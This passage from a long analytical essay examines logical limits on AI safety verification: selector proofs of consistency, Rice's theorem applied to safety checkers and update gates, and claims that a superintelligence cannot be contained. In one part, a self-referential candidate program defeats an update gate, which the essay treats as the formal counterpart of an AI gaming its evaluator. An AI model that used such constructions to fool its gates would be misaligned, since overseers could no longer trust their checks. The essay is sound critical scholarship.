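A question Moshe Vardi asked Artemov in 2021 shows how the idea applies to consistency. It concerns T_ω, the theory that adds Con(PA), Con(T₁), Con(T₂) and so on to PA. Any proof in T_ω uses finitely many axioms, so it is already a proof in some T_n. Con(T_n) is an axiom of T_ω, so the proof doesn't end in a contradiction. This looks like a proof in T_ω that T_ω is consistent, which Gödel's theorem rules out, and Vardi asked what was wrong with it. Artemov (2024) answers in *Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency* that nothing is wrong with it, because it is a selector proof. For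 each proof in T_ω, it supplies an argument in T_ω that this one is not a proof of a contradiction, but it does not prove the sentence Con(T_ω).

### Artemov's proof for Peano arithmetic

PA has no supply of consistency axioms, so its selector is harder to construct. The natural argument for consistency is that every line of a proof in PA is true, so 0 = 0′, which is false, can't be one of them. This argument can't be formalized directly in PA because, by Tarski's theorem, PA has no formula that defines truth for all its sentences. But for each n, PA has a truth formula Tr_n for sentences with at most n alternating blocks of "there is" and "for all". For each such sentence, PA proves that Tr_n holds of it if and only if the sentence itself holds.

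Any single proof has finitely many lines, so some Tr_n covers them all. Given a proof D in PA, the selector does the following:

1. It joins all the lines of D with "and" into one long sentence L, and computes an n large enough for Tr_n to cover L.
2. It writes out a proof of L → Tr_n(L).
3. It writes out a proof of L, which is easy because D already proves each of its own lines.
4. From these it gets Tr_n(L).
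5. It writes out a proof of ¬Tr_n(0 = 0′).
6. It concludes that 0 = 0′ is not a line of D.

PA must then verify that the recipe works for every D. Heck (2019), in *Provability of Consistency*, at first thought that it could not. The recipe uses different truth formulas for different proofs, and a general argument seemed to need "Tr_n" with n as a variable, which PA does not have. But PA can treat the formulas as strings of symbols and show that the recipe always assembles them into a correct proof, without applying a truth formula to anything. Heck accepts this in later posts.

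### Why every instance does not add up to Con(PA)

The verifier proves that, for every x, PA proves that x is not a proof of ⊥. To derive Con(PA) from this, PA would have to remove "PA proves that" for all x at once, but it can do so only for one number at a time.

The principle that allows this is explicit reflection. For each particular number n and sentence P, PA proves

(n : P) → P.

A calculation decides whether n codes a proof of P. If n does, PA proves P, and the conditional follows. If n doesn't, PA proves ¬(n : P), and the conditional holds because its first half is false. Artemov (2025), in *Non-Compact Proofs*, traces the observation to a lecture Gödel gave in 1938, which was not published until 1995. Artemov and a colleague had found it independently by 1992.

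If a variable replaces the particular number, the statement becomes "For every x, if x codes a proof of P, then P", which is equivalent to □P → P. By Löb's theorem, PA proves this only when it proves P. PA can check a given number, but the assumption that some proof exists doesn't specify which number to check. So explicit reflection turns the selector's output into ¬(0 : ⊥), ¬(1 : ⊥) and so on for any given number, but it doesn't turn the verifier into Con(PA).

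*Properties of Selector Proofs* (Gadsby 2025) shows when the last step is possible. A selector proof is compact if all the proofs that the selector produces use axioms from one finite set of PA's axioms, and PA can verify this. PA proves that any finite set of its axioms is trustworthy in the required sense, so from a compact selector proof of F(0), F(1), F(2), … it can derive ∀x F(x). So if PA is consistent, no selector proof of its consistency is compact. Artemov's isn't compact because, as the lines of D become more complicated, the proofs about Tr_n need induction for more and more complicated formulas. In 2019, Lev Beklemishev asked Artemov which consistency proofs Gödel's theorem rules out, and Artemov now answers that it rules out the compact ones.

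### The debate of 2019

Logicians on the Foundations of Mathematics mailing list discussed Artemov's first preprint for several weeks. Chow (2019), in *Forward*, doubted that it contained a new philosophical insight, since it was well known that a theory can prove weaker versions of Con(PA). For example, ZF, the standard set theory without the axiom of choice, proves that any finite set of its own axioms has a model.

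In another message headed *Forward*, Artemov (2019) defended the schema by comparing it with induction. PA states induction as an infinite list of axioms, one for each formula, and nobody objects that it isn't a single sentence. Andrei Popescu (2019), in *Provability of Consistency*, pointed out that using a list of axioms takes only mechanical manipulation of symbols, whereas showing that everything on a list is provable takes reasoning about the system, which needs a logic of its own.

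Chow's sharpest objection was to the argument from non-standard structures. His example was the claim that no three integers have cubes that add up to 42, which was still an open problem when he used it (Chow 2019, again under the heading *Forward*). A computer search found three such integers later that year. If the claim had been true but unprovable in PA, some non-standard structure would have contained three extra elements whose cubes add up to 42. By Artemov's reasoning, the formal sentence would then have been about more than the ordinary integers, and so a poor translation of the claim. The same argument would discredit nearly every formal sentence that number theorists care about, and Chow was not prepared to be that sceptical.

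"The robot's program never issues a command above the limit" is a sentence of the same kind. Suppose PA cannot prove it but can confirm by calculation that the command at any given step is within the limit. A selector proof requires more than this, since PA must also prove that the method for producing these confirmations works for every step. Even then, PA would not have proved the sentence itself, which is what an engineer asking about every step wanted proved.

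Heck raised a different difficulty, which concerns the property that for every n, T proves that n is not a proof of ⊥. Heck called this "Artemov consistency" and showed that a weak fragment of PA proves that every theory with a little arithmetic has it, even the inconsistent theory formed by adding 0 = 0′ to PA as an axiom. If T is inconsistent, it proves everything, including the required statement about n. If T is consistent, n is not a proof of ⊥, and T can confirm that by calculation. Proving that T has the property therefore cannot show that T is consistent.

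The same two cases yield a contrived selector. Given n, it checks whether n codes a proof of ⊥. If not, it writes out the calculation showing that n is not such a proof. If so, it derives "n is not a proof of ⊥" from that proof, since anything follows from a contradiction. PA proves that this selector never fails, and the selector would never fail even if PA were inconsistent.

Artemov accepts that the contrived selector proves the schema but denies that it proves consistency, since in the bad case its output is a fake. He says a genuine consistency proof begins with a "contentual" argument, which is ordinary mathematical reasoning about what the formulas mean. Formalising that argument in PA then certifies that it used no assumptions outside PA. So he told Heck that his own paper had considered and rejected the notion of "Artemov consistency". Heck (2019), replying under the same title,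 still maintained that Artemov's proof was simply an informal proof of that weak statement.

Artemov later added that everyone in this debate relies on informal judgement, because nothing in the formalism explains why Con(PA) expresses consistency and Rosser's version doesn't. That is true, but rejecting Rosser's version requires a judgement about what the sentence means. Accepting Artemov's contentual argument as showing that PA is consistent requires believing that PA's axioms are true, which a sceptic about PA doesn't believe.

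The formal part of Artemov's proof also cannot be used to distinguish a consistent theory from an inconsistent one. His six steps work in any theory T that extends PA. Suppose T is PA with 0 = 0′ as an extra axiom, and D is a proof in T that uses this axiom. Step 3 proves every line of D, including 0 = 0′. Step 5 proves that 0 = 0′ is not true, and step 6 concludes that it is not a line of D. This conclusion is false, yet every step is a correct proof in T. Artemov writes that the value of such a proof "depends on how much trust we invest into T itself".

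### What a selector proof is worth

Gadsby has a result that puts an exact price on these proofs. Let F(x) be a statement that a calculation can settle for each number. Then PA has a selector proof of the list F(0), F(1), F(2), … exactly when it proves

Con(PA) → ∀x F(x).

In one direction, suppose PA proves every item on the list and is consistent. If some F(n) were false, PA could also prove ¬F(n) by calculation, which would make it inconsistent. In the other direction, suppose the conditional holds and take any n. If F(n) is true, PA can prove it by calculation. If F(n) is false, then by the conditional PA is inconsistent, so it proves every sentence, including F(n). PA can carry out both arguments.

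For the consistency schema, F(x) is ¬(x : ⊥), and the condition becomes Con(PA) → Con(PA). PA proves this trivially, since it proves that every sentence implies itself. Gadsby does not say whether the schema is the right way to represent consistency, and notes that the selectors this result supplies are of the contrived kind. Still, it is hard to see how a proof in PA of something equivalent to "if PA is consistent, then PA is consistent" could settle a doubt about PA's consistency.

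The result also explains why PA has no selector proof of the consistency of PA + Con(PA), a limit that Taishi Kurahashi and Morgan Sinclaire independently pointed out to Artemov in February 2019. If it had one, PA would prove that Con(PA) implies the consistency of PA + Con(PA). PA + Con(PA) would then prove its own consistency in the ordinary sense, which Gödel's theorem rules out. PA does have selector proofs of consistency for some theories stronger than itself, such as PA with "slow consistency", a weakened form of Con(PA) that PA still cannot prove.

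Grobner extends Artemov's construction to set theory. Given a proof in ZF, his selector collects the finitely many axioms that the proof uses, writes out ZF's proof that those axioms are consistent, and concludes that the given proof does not end in a contradiction. The method works for every theory that can produce such proofs for its finite parts by a uniform recipe. Grobner builds these steps into his definition of a selector proof of consistency, which excludes the contrived selector without relying on informal judgement. He also points out that Pavel Pudlák had much of the underlying mathematics in 1986. Pudlák had shown that, for PA and ZF, the length of the shortest proof of "no contradiction has a proof of length m or less" grows at most polynomially with m. Grobner subtitles his paper "Ein Märchen" (a fairy tale) and states that selector proofs yield neither Con(T) nor the general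 principle that whatever T proves is true.

### What a self-verifying machine would gain

Artemov writes in his 2026 survey that his theorem removes "a long-standing perceived logical barrier" to theorem provers and AI systems that verify themselves, because formal systems can certify "their actual derivations". He also thinks the theorem undercuts the Lucas–Penrose argument that human minds can do something no machine can.

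Suppose the robot's program reasons in PA and has just found a proof D that a change to its code is safe. Artemov's selector can then produce a proof that D does not contain 0 = 0′. But the engineer can see that by reading D, and Gödel's theorem does not prevent a program from checking a derivation it already has.

Explicit reflection is somewhat more useful. Suppose another program sends the robot a number n that is supposed to code a PA proof that the change is safe. Using only PA's axioms, the robot's program can check n, prove "n codes a proof that the change is safe", and conclude that the change is safe. This lets programs exchange proofs, but it doesn't meet the engineer's original request, which concerned proofs that the program hasn't found yet. For those she needs the general principle □P → P, and Artemov agrees that PA doesn't prove it.

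Artemov also claims that believing a theory consistent no longer requires trusting infinitely many derivations, because a selector proof is one finite object that an independent checker can inspect. However, the checker can establish only that the proof is correct. If the robot's theory were PA plus some axioms that hid a contradiction, Artemov's method would still produce a correct selector proof for it, so the engineer cannot use the proof to determine whether the theory is consistent.

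Artemov also thinks his theorem closes a gap in ordinary program verification. When PA proves that the robot's program never issues a command above the limit, the engineer can rely on the proof only if PA is consistent. On the usual view, she has to assume this from outside PA, but Artemov thinks PA itself can prove it. But another proof in PA wouldn't help an engineer who doubts PA.

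## Whether an algorithm can decide that a program is safe

Instead of relying on the robot's program to prove its own safety, the engineer might look for a separate checker that could take the code of any program and output "safe" or "unsafe", always correctly and in a finite time. No such checker exists, for a reason that Alan Turing found in 1936. This does not imply that nobody can contain or align a highly capable AI system, though several writers on AI have concluded that it does.

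### From halting to harm

The halting problem is to determine, from a program's code and input, whether the program will finish or run forever. Running the program answers the question only if it finishes, because a program that is still running after a year may stop a minute later.

Suppose a program H solved this problem for every program and input. Someone could then write a program D, which takes the code of a program p and does the following:

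1. It uses H to find out whether p halts when p's input is its own code.
2. If H answers yes, D runs for ever. If H answers no, D stops.

When D runs on its own code, it runs forever if H predicts that it will halt, and halts if H predicts that it will run forever. H is wrong either way, so no program solves the halting problem.

A perfect checker for the robot's speed limit of two metres per second would also solve the halting problem. For any program Q that cannot control the motors, we can write a robot program that runs Q and then commands three metres per second. The robot breaks its limit if and only if Q halts, so we could use the checker to determine whether any such Q halts.

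In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice showed that the same is true of almost any question about what programs do. As stated in *A Rice-like theorem for primitive recursive functions* (Hoyrup, 2015), his theorem is that no algorithm can decide any non-trivial property of partial computable functions from the programs that compute them. A partial computable function maps inputs to the outputs that some program computes, and is undefined where the program never answers. A property is non-trivial if some of these functions have it and others don't.

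"Never commands more than two metres per second" is a property of this kind. We can treat the robot's program as a function from all its sensor records so far to the next speed command. If two programs give the same commands for the same records, either both keep to the limit or neither does, even if their code differs. "Has fewer than a thousand lines" is not a property of behaviour, and a checker can decide it by counting. "Never harms anyone" depends on the people nearby as well as on what the program does, which makes it no easier to check.

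Rice's proof generalises the two-step robot example. Suppose a program that never answers on any input lacks the property in question. (If it has the property, the same argument works with the opposite property, since a checker for one also serves for the other.) Some program q has the property. For any program Q, a new program can first run Q and then behave like q. If Q halts, the new program computes the same function as q and so has the property. If Q runs for ever, the new program never answers and so lacks it. A checker for the property would therefore solve the halting problem.

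If a program breaks the speed limit on some sensor record, a computer can still find this out by running the program on all possible records, a few steps at a time. A computer can therefore list all the unsafe programs, but not all the safe ones. If it could list both, it could decide whether any program is safe by waiting to see which list the program appeared on.

### Every program, or this one

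Rice's theorem implies that for every checker there is some program it gets wrong. But for every program there is also a checker that gets it right, either one that always answers "safe" or one that always answers "unsafe". These two checkers don't tell an engineer which answer is right, but the theorem does not stop her from proving that a program of her own choosing is safe.

*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), illustrates this with a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then finishes. It also draws an analogy with mathematics, where no procedure can prove or refute every statement, yet Pythagoras' theorem has a proof.

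The program can be much more complicated than that. The robot's program that caps its own speed commands, for example, might repeat these steps for ever:

1. Read the sensors.
2. Run the planner to get a speed v.
3. If v is above 2, replace it with 2.
4. Send v to the motors.

Step 3 always comes just before step 4, so the proof that the program keeps to its limit holds for any planner that cannot change the other steps or control the motors directly. Suppose the planner starts by searching for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes. Nobody knows whether such a number exists, so nobody knows whether the robot will ever move, but the proof still shows that the program will never command it to exceed its speed limit.

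A particular theory can fail to prove that a safe program is safe. Suppose a robot drives slowly while searching through the proofs in a theory T, and exceeds the speed limit only if it finds a proof of 0 = 0′. The robot keeps to the limit if and only if T is consistent, so by Gödel's second theorem a consistent T of PA's strength cannot prove that it does. T can prove this easily if we add Con(T), the statement that T is consistent, as an axiom.

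### An update that is good if rejected and bad if accepted

Moser and colleagues apply this kind of reasoning to gates. They give each program a deliberately simple "true score", which is 1 if the program halts on input 0 and outputs 1, and 0 otherwise. An update is an improvement if it raises the score. The gate receives the code of the current program p and of a candidate q.

Let p be a program that outputs 0, so its score is 0. On input 0, the candidate q does this:

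1. It runs the gate on p and q.
2. If the gate accepts q, it outputs 0.
3. If the gate rejects q, it outputs 1.

For step 1, q needs access to its own code. Stephen Kleene proved that such programs exist, much as the diagonal lemma shows that there are sentences that refer to themselves. If the gate accepts q, then q scores 0 and is not an improvement, so the gate is unsound. If the gate rejects q, then q scores 1 and is an improvement, so the gate is incomplete. So no gate that always halts is both sound and complete.

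Moser and colleagues acknowledge that, for gates, this comes close to restating Rice's theorem. Their proof also constructs a candidate on which the gate fails, which they consider the formal counterpart of an AI system gaming its evaluator. The construction works for any score that depends only on behaviour and can take two values, one higher than the other. But a cautious designer can choose a gate that makes only the less dangerous mistake, rejecting q.

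Requiring a gate to judge every candidate correctly may be too strict. A search procedure has an easier task, since it only has to return one improvement from a list of proposals if the list contains any. But no search procedure always succeeds, even if it can read the code of the program that generates the list, as Moser and colleagues allow. Suppose the first proposal is a program q that runs the search on this same list, then outputs 0 if the search picks q and 1 otherwise. All the other proposals are copies of p. If the search picks q, then q scores 0 and is not an improvement. If the search picks a copy of p or returns nothing, then q scores 1 and the search has missed an improvement.

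Randomness doesn't help either. Suppose a gate flips coins and, for every pair of programs, gives the right answer with probability at least two thirds. A candidate can't predict the decision, but since the gate halts whatever the coins show, it has only finitely many possible sequences of flips on a given pair. An ordinary program could work through all of them, calculate the exact probability of acceptance, and accept if it is at least one half. This program would be a sound and complete gate that uses no randomness, and we have just seen that no such gate exists.

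Someone might also keep the gate's code secret, which prevents a proposer from writing q on purpose. But the gate would still fail on q if q came up, and a proposer can learn to predict the gate from its past decisions. Moser and colleagues add that their theorems do not cover a gate that consults a human, because such a gate is not a computable procedure, but this leaves open whether the human would judge any better.

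### Deadlines and drift

The guarantees hold again if the score has a time limit. Let a program's bounded score be 1 if it outputs 1 on input 0 within, say, 1,000 steps, and 0 otherwise. A search procedure can generate a fixed number of proposals, each within a time limit, run each one for up to 1,000 steps, and return the first with a higher bounded score than the current program. This procedure always halts. It returns only programs that are better by the bounded score, and it returns one if any proposal it generates is better.

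The trick with q no longer works. To find out whether the search picks it, q would have to run the search, which includes running candidates for up to 1,000 steps each. That takes q past its deadline, so its bounded score is 0. Moser and colleagues have formalised the results about gates, search and deadlines in the proof assistant Lean.

A deadline creates a different problem, called drift. Suppose there are ten tasks, numbered 0 to 9. The true score counts the tasks on which a program eventually outputs 1, and the bounded score counts only those on which it does so before the deadline. The first program, p₀, solves all ten tasks but misses the deadline on every one. The next program, p₁, solves task 0 at once, remains slow on tasks 1 to 8, and fails task 9. With each later update, the program becomes fast on one more task and fails one more.

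| Program | Fast successes | Slow successes | Failures | Bounded score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p₀ | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| p₁ | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| p₂ | 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| p₃ | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| p₄ | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| p₅ | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

A gate that is sound and complete for the bounded score accepts all five updates. The bounded score rises from 0 to 5 while the true score falls from 10 to 5. None of these programs refers to the gate or is designed to exploit it. A delivery robot would drift in the same way if each night it learned a shortcut to one address and stopped visiting another.

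Moser and colleagues suggest periodically repeating the evaluation with a longer deadline. If the deadline were long enough for the slow programs to finish, the gate would compare p₁'s score of 9 with p₀'s 10 and reject the update. But no algorithm can calculate a long enough deadline for every program, because such an algorithm would solve the halting problem. Moser and colleagues do not establish how fast a system can drift if the proposer adapts to the schedule of longer tests.

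### What a gate misses when it demands proof

Some gates, like the Gödel machine's, accept an update only if it comes with a proof in T. Such a gate is sound if T is sound, but it rejects any improvement that T cannot prove. Moser and colleagues show that there are infinitely many such improvements.

The reasoning is easiest to follow for the speed limit. A computer can go through all the proofs in T and list every program that T proves safe. No computer can list all the safe programs and only those, so if T is sound, some safe programs are missing from its list. If only finitely many were missing, someone could add them and complete the list, so infinitely many must be missing.

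With the true score above, the hard part is proving something about the old program. A proof that q improves on p must show that q outputs 1, which can be done by running q, and that p never does. If T already proves that p scores 0, every real improvement on p has a proof. When a program must never break some limit, the hard part is proving something about the new program, because the proof must cover all of its future behavior.

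The engineer cannot infer from "infinitely many" how often her gate will refuse a useful program. If T cannot prove a program safe, it also cannot prove it safe after any number of pointless lines are added, so one missed program already gives infinitely many. Programmers who know about the gate can also write programs that are easy to prove safe, such as the four-step program above.

### Can anyone contain a superintelligence?

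*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) uses the two-step robot program but replaces speeding with harm to humans. The modified program runs another program on a given input and, if that program halts, harms people. A method for deciding whether a given program harms humans on a given input would therefore solve the halting problem. The paper correctly proves that no such method exists.

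To extend this to superintelligence, they assume that a superintelligent machine can simulate every possible program and can perform at least one harmful operation. Checking this one machine in every situation is then as hard as checking every program. They call a machine "containable" if some control strategy stops it from acting when there is reason to predict harm, "and allows it otherwise".

The last part of this definition rules out the strategy of never letting the machine act. That strategy is trivial to compute and would prevent all the harm the machine's actions could do, but it would also block harmless actions. Alfonseca and colleagues have ruled out a perfect method for separating harmful actions from harmless ones, though their title suggests that nobody can contain the machine. They also conclude that we must at best accept "an arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate" in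 judging which machines are harmful. Some error is unavoidable, but a designer can ensure that every error is a refusal of something harmless.

IMDEA Networks, a co-author's institute, went further still in its press notice, *The challenge of controlling a Superintelligent Artificial Intelligence*, announcing that it "would not be possible to control a superintelligent AI".

CSER objects to the assumption that the machine will run arbitrary programs, since engineers could build an AI that does not. A person with pencil and paper could in principle carry out any program too, but people have reasons for choosing which computations to do. The four-step robot suggests another reply. Even if its planner can run any program, the robot stays within its limit of two metres per second, because step 3 blocks any faster command. Universal computing power makes harm undecidable only if the result of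 an arbitrary computation can trigger the harmful operation.

Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate this kind of reply. Formal verification, they write, works only for highly restricted programs and inputs, and we could not accept such restrictions in a machine meant to help with epidemics, poverty and climate change. They have a point about harm, which is harder to specify than a speed limit. Nobody can list every sentence that might start a war if the wrong person read it. But this problem of specification would remain even if the halting problem were solvable. CSER also accepts that a program can be predictable in principle and still have consequences that nobody foresees.

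### Finite machines

Turing's proof concerns machines with unlimited memory, which no real computer has. If a computer has a million bits of memory and receives no input, it has at most 2^1,000,000 possible states. If it is still running after that many steps, it must have returned to an earlier state, so it will repeat the same sequence of states forever. The halting problem for such a machine is therefore decidable, although this method would take far too long to use in practice.

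Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, argues that finiteness doesn't offer a way out even in principle. For him, an alignment property is any set of partial computable functions, namely the ones that count as safe. Rice's theorem applies to these directly. For finite systems he relies on a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950: no algorithm can list all the sentences of first-order logic that are true in every finite structure. (First-order logic is the ordinary logic of "for all" and "there is", applied to individual objects.)

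The proof relies on the fact that, for any machine M, we can write a sentence that describes a complete run of M, from start to halt, as a grid with time along one side and memory cells along the other. Some finite grid fits this description if and only if M halts. The negation of the sentence is therefore true in every finite structure if and only if M never halts. With a list of all the sentences true in every finite structure, we could identify every machine that never halts, and so solve the halting problem.

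Therefore, no algorithm can certify every true safety property across finite systems of all sizes. Gumbau Mezquita concedes that the question is decidable for any one finite system, though deciding it is sometimes hopelessly slow. This covers the engineer's case, since she has one robot with a known amount of memory. Trakhtenbrot's theorem also doesn't prevent her from proving a guarantee for robots with any amount of memory, because the argument about steps 3 and 4 doesn't depend on how much memory a robot has.

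He then considers systems that rewrite themselves by a rule that produces each version from the one before. If the rule makes at least one safe program unsafe and meets some technical conditions, no algorithm can decide for every program whether a rewrite will preserve its safety status. He points out that this is Rice's theorem again, applied to the property of keeping the same safety status. He therefore concludes that we can certify lasting safety only for a system whose behaviour has stopped changing.

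That conclusion is false, as a simple example shows. Suppose a nightly rewrite adds one word to a robot's greeting and doubles its top speed if that speed is above one metre per second. The rule makes some safe robots unsafe, as the theorem requires. But a robot with a top speed of exactly one metre per second stays at that speed forever, even though its greeting keeps growing. A two-line proof by induction shows that every future version is safe. This robot is hardly a general intelligence, but any obstacle to certifying one would have to come from something about general intelligence, because the theorem only concerns a method that works for every program.

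### Complexity is not danger

Two other impossibility arguments rely on Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that prints a given string. In the 1970s Gregory Chaitin showed that for any sound theory T there is a limit n such that T never proves that a particular string has complexity above n, even though all but finitely many strings do. The argument uses a program that searches T's proofs for one showing that some string has complexity above n, and prints the first such string it finds. The program consists of a fixed part and the number n, so for a large enough n it is shorter than n bits. If it found a proof, it would print a string that no program that short can print, so there is no such proof.

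Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, applies this to chatbots. Vassilev, who works at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, calls a system aligned if it processes acceptable prompts and blocks those that its operator's policy forbids. He concludes that under any policy, some harmful prompts will get through. However, the unprovable truth in his proof is "every algorithm that outputs x is of length > n", where x is a forbidden prompt. A filter only has to determine whether a prompt is forbidden, not how long a program must be to print it. His proof also uses an algorithm that goes through the forbidden prompts one by one, which assumes that they can be recognised.

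Suppose a policy forbids all prompts that contain the word "bomb". There are infinitely many such prompts, so Vassilev's theorem applies, yet one line of code can block them all. Real policies are much harder to enforce, and Vassilev describes many ways attackers use ambiguous language to get around them, but his theorem does not explain why these attacks succeed. His version for prompts of limited length is also flawed, because in one of its two cases the supposed unprovable truth is not true.

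Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, builds on Vassilev's paper. He encodes a system's input and output, together with the policy, as a single string x, and writes P(x) to mean that the output complies with the policy. He proves that, once n is large enough, a sound theory cannot prove any statement of the form "P(x), and the complexity of x is greater than n". He infers that no fixed verifier can certify all the compliant cases whose complexity exceeds a given bound.

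But the unprovable part is the claim about complexity, and a verifier only has to prove P(x). Let x record a million random digits from the robot's sensors, along with a command for 1.5 metres per second. The complexity of x is enormous, but proving that the command complies only requires checking that 1.5 is less than 2. The same is true of any policy for which a program can decide whether a single record complies, because T can prove each compliant case by calculation. Hasan recommends attaching a proof of compliance to each output instead of relying on a universal verifier. This is sensible, but it would be impossible for some compliant outputs if they really had no proof in T.

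### From undecidable to misaligned

In *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (*PNAS Nexus*, 2026), Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues claim to prove that misalignment is inevitable. By alignment they mean acting consistently with human values, but they do not formalise this in the main article. They describe their formal result, which is in a supplement, as showing that it is undecidable whether anyone can control a group of agents and whether the agents' behaviour will converge. They derive it from the halting problem.

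A result like this limits what an algorithm can find out about all possible groups of agents, so it doesn't show that misalignment is inevitable, which is a claim about what the agents will do. A system might act on human values for as long as it exists even if no general method could have predicted that. The preprint *Neurodivergent Influenceability as a Contingent Solution to the AI Alignment Problem* (2025) also infers too much when it concludes from facts about universal computation that any AI capable of general intelligence will explore behaviour outside predictable constraints. A universal computer's ability to run any program doesn't determine which programs it will run.

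The experiments by Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues have no bearing on whether perfect alignment is mathematically impossible, though they may be some evidence of how easily chatbots are swayed. Language models held ten debates on ethical topics in two settings. In one, a human provoked commercial models with contrary arguments, and in the other, two open models did the same to other open models. The researchers analysed 1,029 comments and found that the open models changed their opinions more often and covered a wider range of ideas. They take this as support for letting diverse agents keep one another in check.

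*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) draws a more careful conclusion from similar mathematics. It cites a result that checking alignment over all inputs is undecidable for systems that can run any program. For simple feed-forward neural networks, the same check is NP-hard, so no efficient method is likely to work in every case. The paper concludes only that we should not expect a general procedure for certifying alignment in open-ended use, and accepts that some restricted systems may be easy to verify.

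### Programs that always stop

*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) accepts Rice's theorem and proposes a way to work around it. The method is to start with a finite set of components that provably have the desired property and combine them only in ways that provably preserve it, instead of inspecting an arbitrary finished system. Infinitely many systems can be built this way, and all of them have the property.

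The 2024 preprint *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* works through the case of a neural network. A feed-forward network passes its input through a fixed number of layers, so it always finishes. If the input has L bits, there are 2^L possible inputs, and in principle one could check the output for each. A 300-bit input already has more possible values than there are atoms in the observable universe.

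Melo and colleagues therefore prefer to add a "judge", a program that checks each output and replaces any it rejects with an acceptable default. Step 3 of the robot's program is a very simple judge. A judge can check an output only if the model halts. A network always halts, but an agent that calls the network in a loop may not, so they would add a counter that forces the agent into a final state after a set number of steps.

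They write that guaranteed halting also makes other properties decidable, including alignment. This is true if there are finitely many possible inputs, as with their network, but not in general. Some programming languages allow only programs that terminate. In the simplest of these, the number of times a loop repeats is fixed before it starts, and the programs compute what logicians call primitive recursive functions. Matos (2016), in *Primitive recursive functions versus partial recursive functions*, notes that Rice's theorem is false for these functions. For instance, we can decide whether such a program outputs 1 on input 0 by running it until it stops.

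But we cannot decide in general whether such a program ever outputs more than 2. For any program Q, consider a program that takes a number n, runs Q for n steps, and outputs 3 if Q has halted by then and 1 if it hasn't. This new program always terminates, and it outputs 3 for some n if and only if Q halts. Hoyrup works out exactly which properties are decidable for languages of this kind.

Melo and colleagues note that even where alignment is decidable, the answer may be that the system is misaligned. They expect the main practical difficulty to be writing a judge that captures what people value.

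These restrictions might still leave a machine useful for hard problems, although Alfonseca and colleagues suggest otherwise. If a computation is sure to finish within a known time limit, a programmer can write it with loops of bounded length, and people can only use results that arrive within their lifetimes. However, an interpreter written in such a language cannot run all of the language's programs. If it could, a programmer could use it to write a program that takes n, runs the nth program in the language on n, and adds 1. This program would differ from every program in the language, including itself, which is impossible. A gate written in such a language could therefore run candidates only up to some limit, which is what a gate with a deadline does anyway.

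Gumbau Mezquita replies to Melo and colleagues that a guarantee for one finite, halting machine is not enough, because a system that modifies itself needs a guarantee for whatever it becomes next. This is a good objection to checking each version from scratch, but a weaker one to building from safe components, provided the system can rewrite itself only by operations that preserve the property. The robot could then redesign its planner any number of times, but it could not change step 3, even to set a lower limit for icy days, unless its designers had already proved that kind of change safe.

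## What a system's own word about its safety or values is worth

Rice's theorem allows for a checker that is never wrong because it returns "don't know" whenever it cannot decide a case. But an engineer might have such a checker without knowing that it is never wrong. If she asks it whether its answers are reliable, she has the same reason to doubt that answer as any other.

### Accurate, and known to be accurate

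Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, turned this difference into a theorem. It depends on three strict definitions:

- A system is accurate if every answer it gives is correct. It may abstain as often as it likes.
- People trust a system if they assume that it is accurate. They may have good reasons for this, or bad ones.
- A system has human-level reasoning if it can solve every instance of a task for which a human has a provably correct solution.

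The theorem states that no system can have all three properties. Take the task of deciding whether a given program always halts, and let A be an accurate system for this task. Assume for now that A itself always halts. Someone can then write a program K that does the following:

1. It runs A on K's own code.
2. If A answers "always halts", K loops for ever.
3. If A answers anything else, K stops.

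If A answered "always halts", K would loop and A would be wrong. An accurate A therefore never gives that answer, so K halts. A can't truthfully answer "doesn't always halt" either, which leaves only "don't know". But anyone who assumes that A is accurate can use this reasoning as a short proof that K halts. A can't give that answer, so it lacks human-level reasoning.

The full proof also covers systems that may run forever or make random choices. In that case, K receives a program P and a record of a run of A on P. If the record is genuine and ends with the answer "P always halts", K runs P on the same two inputs and returns an altered version of the result. Otherwise K stops at once. If A is accurate, K always halts. But if A ever gave that answer about K, running K on its own code and the record of that answer would make it call itself forever.

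Panigrahy and Sharan prove several variants. For any time limit, some program has a short proof that it won't finish in time, but A must abstain on that program unless A itself runs for nearly as long as the limit. A second variant replaces halting with never entering certain "harmful" states, provided that A always halts and never enters them itself. A third requires only that the probability with which A answers "halts" be within 0.25 of the true probability. Even then, some program provably halts with probability at least 0.99 while A always abstains.

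How much this shows about AI depends on the definitions. The engineer assumes that A is accurate when she proves that K halts. If she is wrong about A, K may loop forever, however carefully she reasoned. Without that assumption, she can prove only that K halts if A is accurate, and a machine can prove that too. A second machine that assumed A was accurate could also conclude that K halts.

A is the only system that cannot use the premise this way. If A assumed its own accuracy, concluded that K halts and gave that answer, K would loop and the assumption would be false. So an accurate system sometimes has to avoid acting on the true assumption that it is accurate.

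The definition of human-level reasoning is also strict, since a system that fails a single puzzle about itself doesn't qualify. People would fail a similar test, and nobody would conclude that they reason below human level. Suppose a program waits a minute for an engineer to type "this program halts", loops forever if she types it, and halts if she doesn't. An engineer who never types anything false can't type the sentence, even though she can see that the program will therefore halt.

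Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that a system limited in this way could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. They add that training a new version of A to answer correctly about K doesn't remove the limit, because someone can build another K around the new version.

### Lucas, Penrose and the missing premise

Turing had made a similar remark in 1947: "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent". The philosopher John Lucas in 1961 and the physicist Roger Penrose in 1989 took Gödel's theorem to show something more ambitious, that human minds can do what no machine can. In outline, the argument runs:

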